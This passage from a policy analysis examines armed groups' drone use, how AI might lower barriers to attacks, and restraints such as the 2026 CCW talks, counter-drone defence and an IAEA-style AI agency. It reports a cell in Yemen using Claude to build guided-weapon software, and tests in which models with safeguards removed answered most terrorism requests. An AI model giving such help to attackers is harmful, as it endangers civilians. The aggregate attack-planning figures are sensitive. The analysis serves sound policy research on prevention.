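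| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | Regular surveillance and bombing in the 2010s | Commercial drones | Sustained force while it held territory |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), Syria | Drones helped it overthrow the Assad government in December 2024 | Its own workshops | Sustained force |
| JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel | 187 attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026 | Probably commercial drones | Repeated attacks |
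| Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), Mali | About 25 drones in one attack in March 2026 | Probably commercial drones; Ukrainian training, by its own account | Repeated attacks |
| Chin National Army, Myanmar | A dedicated drone unit | Modified commercial drones | Probably repeated attacks |

The groups that sustained a drone force had a state sponsor or governed territory. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, describes the Houthis as key innovators who increasingly fly jet-powered drones, in large enough numbers to overwhelm air defences. They could hardly have built that force without Iran. Islamic State and HTS relied less on sponsors, but both controlled land where they could run workshops and practise.

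A state sponsor can also limit what a group acquires. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that governments will keep their help limited and deniable, because they fear escalation and may not want a group to develop capabilities they didn't foresee. Even so, states have shared drones much more readily than fissile material, which no government is known to have given to an armed group.

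*Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* (Schlindwein, 2026) reports that combat drones have killed thousands of civilians in Sudan, where the army is at war with a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces. Both sides contributed to that toll over many attacks. It shows that drones can kill on a large scale without advanced AI if a war lasts long enough and the supply of drones continues.

Mexican cartels also drop explosives from drones, and Mexico's army counted 260 such attacks in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Cartels have more money than most rebels and long experience of smuggling. But they want profit, and an attack that killed thousands would bring a response that ruined their business. Still, in an interview summarised by Small Wars Journal, the scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown says that many traditional distinctions between terrorist and criminal groups no longer hold. A cartel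 that fights the army for control of a town has much the same use for drones as a rebel group.

### What one attack in Mali required

In its first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs on a rival militia, and neither exploded. The group has since averaged about five drone attacks a month.

The FLA, a separatist group that sometimes fights alongside JNIM, started later and advanced faster. Its spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. The FLA's predecessor first used attack drones in July 2024, and on 11 March 2026 the FLA attacked a military camp at Gao airport with about 25 of them.

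In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) estimated the preparation needed for the drone attack at Gao, using training data from Ukraine adjusted for local conditions. The 18 pilots would have needed about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours each. They would have used up about 180 drones in practice, seven for every one flown in the attack. Around 54 other people would have supported them, and preparations may have begun 20 months earlier. Russian air defences reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

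These figures are modelled and have wide margins of error, but they fit other evidence that good pilots take a long time to train. Lyammouri and Milnes point out that people piloted the drones in the attack, so it did not meet stricter definitions of a swarm, although many reports called it one. Reuters describes a video from Mali in which a drone "locks on" to a vehicle. That could mean tracking software or a pilot's aim, so it is weak evidence that the group is using AI.

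Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, keeps the Sahel's armed groups from doing greater damage. The groups have tried most of the advanced tactics but use none of them on a large scale. During a large offensive in April 2026, the FLA released footage of only four drone strikes on the city of Kidal. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, almost certainly more than all the region's armed groups combined have flown in attacks since 2023. A group would need a drone industry or a state sponsor to approach that rate.

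Even in small numbers, drones have changed the war. Reuters reports that the groups have taken away the air superiority that government jets and helicopters once provided, and Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, concludes that accessible drones have given non-state actors an advantage. Weak defences are part of the reason. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents they studied. The same groups would probably achieve less against a well-equipped army.

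### Lone attackers and small cells

Outside war zones, most known drone plots have failed. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers are increasingly interested in drones but that most of their plots came to nothing. In 2024 American authorities stopped one plot against a Pride parade in Phoenix and another against a power station in Nashville. Belgian police foiled a plot against the prime minister and other politicians in October 2025. A month later, Australian police arrested seven people in Queensland who had 20 kg of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone.

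Small groups with links to soldiers or insurgents have gone further and attacked national leaders. Attackers flew two explosive drones at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018, and other attackers used drones to strike the Iraqi prime minister's home in 2021, but both men survived.

Police records are biased towards plotters who made mistakes, since they leave out those who escaped notice. But a deadly drone attack in a Western city would be hard to miss, and neither Dass nor Paterson and Khalil describe a lone attacker who has killed anyone with an armed drone. Buying a drone is easier than obtaining explosives or testing a weapon, either of which could alert the police. A lone attacker also has no territory in which to practise.

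The likely damage from a drone attack is also small. Dass says that most commercial drones can carry only 2 to 5 kg, and expects an attack to cause more panic than physical harm. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article on what the war in Ukraine means for terrorism, presents the threat as more serious because cheap drones allow precise attacks at little risk to the attacker.

Many attackers will see no reason to use drones. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Even people angry about AI have used old weapons, as in two incidents from April 2026 that Yannick Veilleux-Lepage describes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). A man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, and somebody fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data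 centre.

### Fewer pilots, engineers and planners

AI could reduce the need for pilots, who take longest to train. If one person could supervise all 25 drones in an attack like the one at Gao, the team would shrink by less than a quarter, from 72 people to 55, because most of its members were not pilots. AI could reduce the number of drones needed by more. If the group no longer needed 180 drones for practice, it would have enough for seven more attacks of the same size. AI could therefore relieve part of the shortage that Lyammouri and Milnes consider the main limit, although the group would still need some drones for testing.

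Terminal guidance would also help more of the drones reach their targets. The gain would probably be smaller in the Sahel than in Ukraine, because few bases in the Sahel have effective jammers. The guidance would matter more as governments improved their defences.

The need for engineers may be falling too, because AI has become so good at writing software and a group might also buy a finished guidance module, as armies do. This weakens Paterson and Khalil's argument that most domestic extremists could not develop autonomous navigation because it takes advanced coding, specialist knowledge and testing facilities. Testing is a more lasting obstacle, because software that works on a computer may fail in the air, and a group hiding from the police cannot hold many trials.

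A smaller team is also easier to keep secret. If each member of a plot had an independent 2 percent chance of giving it away, the police would learn of a 72-member plot about 77 percent of the time and a five-member plot about 10 percent of the time. In real plots the risk varies by member, and one careless person may be riskier than ten careful ones. Still, informers and defectors have long been among the best protections against large conspiracies, and they become less useful as the number of people falls.

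AI can help attackers plan by translating documents, researching targets and organising what it finds, but it can't give an inexperienced attacker practice or steady nerves. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because of stress, poor preparation or incompetence.

### Evidence that AI has helped attackers

Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) describes the clearest case of AI doing the work of engineers. A cell in northern Yemen used Anthropic's Claude in three programmes to develop guided rockets and missiles. Claude helped produce software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. The cell test-fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon.

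The case shows that a small group can get substantial engineering help from AI and still end up without a weapon. It came to light because the cell used the AI developer's own service. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers could have done similar work without the developer knowing, so the known cases probably understate how many groups have tried.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which an AI system assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). AI didn't necessarily cause those deaths, because some of the attackers might have done the same with a search engine. According to CSIS, an Indian charge sheet about a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 says the main suspect consulted both ChatGPT and YouTube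 about making a weapon. It would be very hard to work out how much ChatGPT added.

Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 AI models. It judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Two open-weight models with their safeguards removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. These results are good evidence that safeguards are unreliable, but weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody tested whether people who received the answers could carry out an attack.

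Most documented misuse of AI by extremists involves propaganda. Combating Terrorism Center research describes thousands of extremist images and translations made with AI, but only occasional use of AI to help with operations. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, even though such an attack requires no explosives and AI has made parts of it much easier.

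### The disagreement over terrorism in 2026

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They argue that terrorist groups are cautious because failure wastes scarce resources and can expose the whole organisation. They predict that less skilled attackers will become modestly more competent, but that few attacks will be highly sophisticated.

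Others are more alarmed. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports analysts' view that the jihadist movement is too fractured to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the 11 September 2001 attacks, but that advanced technologies now pose an equally dangerous threat. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, fears that developers are creating models they cannot control.

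Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, take a middle position. They think AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely ones only moderately worse, and warn that small gains in efficiency can add up. They doubt that written instructions can replace practical experience. Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective late in the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its skilled engineers had been killed. An AI system could preserve some of what such engineers knew, but not the skill they had gained by building and testing.

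Islamic State's advice on AI has been unimpressive so far. In June 2025 the magazine of its Afghan branch declared that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew this as a mistake. The magazine also suggested using chatbots for business ideas such as modest fashion. Broekaert and Clarke found that it showed a shallow understanding of the technology.

Much of this disagreement is about how well past behaviour predicts future behaviour. The evidence so far favours CSIS, since attackers still mostly use guns and ordinary bombs. But early failures are a poor guide to what a group will do later. Broekaert and Clarke write that groups typically experiment badly, improve by trial and error, and then make a breakthrough. JNIM went from two bombs that didn't explode to 187 attacks in about three years. The failed rocket test in Yemen could be the start of a similar process, or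 it could lead nowhere, as al-Qaeda's work on chemical weapons did.

Modest improvements can also matter more than they seem to. If AI raised the share of plots that succeed from 5 to 10 percent, 90 percent would still fail, but the number of successful attacks would double.

### Which levels are within reach

Any group that can get explosives, and some individuals, could plausibly use a single guided drone now. Better guidance would make success more likely, but it wouldn't remove the need for explosives or the risk of arrest. Groups with a refuge can also carry out repeated attacks, as some have in the Sahel. A cell in a well-policed country would find this much harder, because each attack leaves evidence that helps investigators find the people behind it.

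Modest progress in AI could allow more groups that already hold territory to field a sustained force. The richest of them might be able to afford one, since a thousand drones a month at $500 each would cost $6 million a year. They would have more trouble finding enough explosives and importing that many drones without losing shipments. A state sponsor could solve both problems, so the number of groups that field such a force may depend more on governments' choices than on AI.

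Nuclear-scale destruction with drones remains far beyond any armed group. If 75 percent of the drones reached their targets and each of those killed one person, an attacker would have to launch 120,000 to match the lower estimate of deaths at Hiroshima. That is 4,800 times as many as the FLA flew at Gao. If each drone carried a kilogram of explosive, the attack would require 120 tonnes, or 6,000 times the amount of explosive material that police found in Queensland. No group could launch an attack this large just by downloading better software. It would need something that doesn't yet exist, such as large autonomous swarms for sale on the black market, an automated factory it could run in secret, or a state's robot army it could hack and take over.

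A contagious pathogen is the more likely way for a small group to kill a very large number of people, and it would not require robots. AI could help with the science, and CSIS reports that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A group would still need materials, a laboratory and people with practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo had money but lacked people with that skill in biology.

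The group would also have to want mass destruction. The FLA wants to govern northern Mali, and even Islamic State has supporters it would rather not kill. CSIS is more worried about cults and "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and have no supporters to lose. So far, most people who want mass destruction have been isolated or badly organised, while the groups able to run a large operation have usually had political goals that gave them a reason to stop short of it. AI could weaken that protection by reducing the number of people and the amount of organisation a large attack requires.

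## What can restrain weapons whose inputs cannot be withheld

When anyone can copy or buy a weapon's inputs, governments have to restrain it in other ways. They can agree on rules for its use, inspect the people who develop it, build defences against it, or threaten whoever uses it. How well these measures work depends heavily on who wants the weapon and how badly they want it.

### The November 2026 review conference

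International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. They had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years when they met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement.

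Most governments wanted to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 30 days over 2027 and 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

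The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked only for "an instrument", which need not be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that favour a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines at the conference. Russia delayed the opening day by objecting to the agenda, and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Russia is partly right, since deliberately attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. The laws are less clear about how much a commander must know about a drone's likely targets before launching it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that the commander remains accountable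 because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But a commander who sent a drone to search a town for an hour might claim that nobody could have predicted what it would attack.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft was weakened on the final night of talks. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

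CCW members have adopted a mandate for a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one member can block the draft and later its adoption as a protocol.

The consensus rule serves a purpose because a text that Russia and the United States had accepted could bind countries that are building the weapons, which a majority vote cannot do. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

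In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged dissatisfied states to "take the issue elsewhere". The obvious place is the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote. Most of the world's states used that route in 2017 to agree on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way.

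### Bans on landmines and blinding lasers

Landmines are cheap and easy to make, so nobody could have stopped their spread by withholding an input. Supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel mines failed to get one through the CCW and negotiated the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside it. The treaty now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from the mine-clearance charity MAG.

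The treaty has been much weaker where governments expect to need mines. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, have withdrawn, citing regional security. Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow this. The campaigners who monitor the ban found new use of mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 other countries.

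Withdrawals from the mine ban treaty suggest that a state may respect a ban while it feels safe and leave when it fears an invasion. Casualty figures are less informative about the treaty's effect. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but many of the victims stepped on explosives left over from earlier fighting.

The ban on blinding lasers has been more successful. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and no army has made them a regular part of warfare. Governments acted before the weapons had spread, and they gave up little because the protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The ban shows that the consensus rule doesn't always prevent agreement, but it is weak evidence that a treaty can restrain the use of a weapon that armies badly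 want.

Autonomous weapons are closer to landmines in this respect. Armies already use drones that steer themselves past jammers, and having software choose the target as well would let them use fewer pilots. A ban would also be harder to check than a ban on landmines. Anyone who finds an anti-personnel mine can recognize it, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting.

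Wreckage sometimes helps show whether a drone attacked without waiting for an operator's permission, as it did with Russia's V2U, which had no radio link to one. But finding a radio doesn't show whether the drone waited, and the best evidence would be records held by the army that launched it.

Armies might be more likely to follow a narrower rule. Stop Killer Robots particularly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and an army could accept that while still using autonomous weapons against vehicles or incoming drones. Accepting the rule would still be a sacrifice, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine.

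A ban on autonomy would not prevent most of the harm that drones do now. According to UN figures cited by NPR, drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and people still controlled them. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. This easy access is a good reason to dislike a two-year delay, but it also limits what any treaty could achieve, because a criminal group will not sign one. A treaty could affect such groups only indirectly, by stopping governments from producing and selling weapons that would otherwise reach them.

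### An AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Some proposals would regulate the development of AI instead of its use in war. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This body would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres also said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

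Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, helped to draft an agreement that would halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft limits research as well as chips, because AI would otherwise keep improving through better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check that others were obeying the limits on research, and warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

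| Where inspectors would look | What they would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI developers | Research plans, code, experiment records and work computers | Protecting trade secrets, and making sure nobody can fool the AI tools that review the code |
| Declared data centres | Training methods and data, and what people use the models for | Privacy, and chips that nobody has declared |
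| Chip designers and factories | Designs and finished chips | Useful only if the agreement also limits better chips |
| Suspected secret projects | Whistleblowers' reports, interviews, files, premises and intelligence | Few physical traces |

Several of these measures have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse. No government has used that right, so even a strong inspection power may do little if governments are reluctant to use it.

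Inspectors could look for hidden AI research much as the IAEA looks for missing nuclear material, by testing a developer's models and checking whether they had improved by more than the declared work could explain. But the IAEA can weigh plutonium and estimate the error in its measurements. Progress in AI has no comparable unit, so inspectors would find it much harder to decide how large an unexplained gain should worry them.

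Small experiments are the biggest gap. Scher cites research on Meta's Llama 3 and on DeepSeek-V3 which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of the new methods in these models. Measured by total computation, the figure was around 10²¹ calculations, which eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could do in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

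Researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and larger experiments are easier to detect. Researchers are also scarce. Scher estimates that tens of thousands are relevant to frontier progress, and guesses that making the work illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's progress would then take 10 to 100 years.

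Scher calls that guess speculative, and automation could undermine it. A secret project that could run many copies of an AI system would need few human researchers, and the threat of prison would not deter the copies. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same legal objections, but only if they knew where the systems were running.

Even a successful agency would affect only some AI-enabled weapons. It could delay AI that does years of weapons research in months, but it would do very little about drones guided by small vision models that already exist. Under Scher's draft, companies could also keep offering their existing large models.

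AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear model because AI is a general-purpose technology. The alternative is to regulate AI sector by sector, as governments do with electricity. One authority can certify aircraft and another can approve medical devices, and each knows what a dangerous failure looks like in its field. For weapons, this approach would include military testing standards, stricter licences for explosives, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A government can introduce such rules without its rivals' agreement, and some of them apply to physical inputs that a weapon designed with AI would still need.

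One weakness of regulating by sector is that civilian regulators rarely have authority over armed forces. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Standards also depend on users wanting to comply. And one large model may advise on both rockets and pathogens, leaving no single sector's regulator responsible for it. Sector rules therefore seem better suited to drones and materials, while the most capable general models need their own oversight.

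### Counter-drone defence

Defence needs no cooperation from the attacker, and it can often stop up to 80 percent of a wave of Shaheds. The table uses the prices given earlier and assumes that half of all interceptors hit, so stopping one drone takes two interceptors on average.

| Interceptor | Drone | Cost of stopping one drone | Compared with the drone's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $4 million | Shahed, $35,000 | $8 million | About 230 times as much |
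| Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | Shahed, $35,000 | $5,000 | One-seventh |
| Sting interceptor drone, $2,500 | FPV drone, $500 | $5,000 | 10 times as much |

Cheap interceptors have reversed the cost advantage of the Shahed but not that of the smallest drones. Sting interceptors would cost less than the Shahed they destroyed even if only one in 13 hit. But a Sting costs more than an FPV drone, so defenders need something cheaper against FPVs, such as guns, nets or jamming.

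A government may reasonably spend $8 million to protect a power station from a drone, because the station would cost far more to rebuild. Over a long war, though, the government may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

A partial defence is much more useful against drones than against nuclear weapons. If defenders stop 80 percent of 1,000 Shaheds, 200 get through, and the attacker has spent $175,000 for each of them. Stopping 90 percent halves the number that get through and doubles the attacker's cost for each to $350,000. A defence that stopped 90 percent of 100 nuclear warheads would still let ten through, enough to destroy several cities. Because the damage from drones grows gradually with their number, defence can provide some of the restraint that controls on material provide for nuclear weapons.

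Autonomy will make some of this harder. Jamming does much less to a drone that no longer needs its operator, and a drone that sends no radio signals is also harder to detect. Defenders will have to rely more on cameras, radar and physical interception. They can use the same vision software in their interceptors, so its spread also helps them.

An attacker can choose one target, while a defender has to protect many. Suppose a country put 20 Sting interceptors at each of 1,000 important sites. The interceptors would cost $50 million, which most governments could afford, but the radars and trained crews would cost much more. If half the interceptors hit, each site could stop about ten drones. A group that sent 25 drones at one site, as the FLA did in Mali, would still get about 15 through.

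Armies in the Sahel rarely use counter-drone systems. Giving them basic equipment and training would probably do more against drone attacks there than another round of talks on autonomous weapons. The same help would do less in a peaceful city, where police cannot guard every crowd, jamming may disrupt other radio users, and debris from downed drones can hurt people.

### Deterrence and attribution

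A threat of punishment deters attackers only if they have something to lose and expect to be identified. Both conditions usually hold for a state that launches a large drone attack, since thousands of drones need factories, storage and launch sites that other governments can watch. They hold partly for armed groups that govern territory, such as the Houthis, and least for a small cell.

Evidence from the weapon may not identify the attacker. Debris from a nuclear explosion can help scientists work out where the material came from, and only a few states are plausible sources. Serial numbers on a drone's parts may lead to a manufacturer or a middleman, but armies on both sides of a war can use the same Chinese motor. Software downloaded from a public website provides even less evidence, because every user has an identical copy. If the drone flew by itself, there is no radio signal to trace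 to an operator.

Attribution is still often possible. Many armed groups claim their attacks because they want publicity, and investigators also have witnesses, phone records and informers. Cases in which somebody wants to mislead are more dangerous. A state could supply a group and deny it, or a group could use common drones to provoke a war between two governments. Waiting for better evidence reduces that danger, but a government under public pressure to retaliate may find that hard.

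The risk of an attack also depends on how many actors have the weapon. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance per year of using it in a major attack, independently of the others. With nine actors, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 9 percent. With 100 it is 63 percent, and with 1,000 an attack is almost certain. To keep the risk from 1,000 actors as low as the risk from nine, deterrence would have to reduce each actor's chance to about 1 in 11,000 per year. Real actors are not equally likely to attack, and their decisions are not independent, but the calculation shows why deterrence that is good enough for a few nuclear states may fail when many groups have a dangerous weapon.

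Other ways of influencing motives also work differently for drones. American security guarantees gave allies a reason to do without nuclear weapons, but NATO wants drones for its defence, so its members are buying large numbers of them. Sanctions have not kept AI processors out of Russia's drones, and norms do not restrain someone who hates society.

Pressure on sponsors looks more promising, because few states arm such groups. A government that expected to be held responsible for every attack made with drones it supplied would have a reason to keep the most capable ones for itself. But the threat has to be believable, and Iran continued to support the Houthis through years of sanctions.

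### Which measures suit which actors

The judgements below are approximate. "Small groups" means cells and individuals without territory.

| Measure | States | Armed groups with territory | Small groups | Does it depend on acting early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Moderate, weaker in a war for survival | Weak, except where a group wants recognition | Almost none | Yes |
| Inspection of advanced AI development | Potentially strong, if the major powers agree | Indirect, by delaying the models they could copy | Indirect, for the same reason | Yes, very much |
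| Sector standards and licences | Weak for armed forces | Weak | Moderate, mainly through explosives and biological materials | Partly |
| Counter-drone defence | Moderate to strong | Strong where armies have the equipment | Moderate at guarded sites, weak elsewhere | No |
| Deterrence | Strong for large attacks | Moderate, often through a sponsor | Weak | No |

Against small groups, the most useful measures are still ordinary police work, control of explosives and protection of the most likely targets. These work without knowing which software an attacker has. They would work much less well against a contagious pathogen.

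Timing matters most for measures aimed at AI itself. An agreement to limit AI research is easier to verify while progress depends on thousands of people and large data centres than after AI systems can do the research on a few chips. Rules on autonomous weapons are less urgent, since states can ban a weapon after it has spread, as they did with landmines. But by 2028, when the CCW's experts are due to finish their draft, more armies will probably have built their plans around autonomous drones and will have more to give up.
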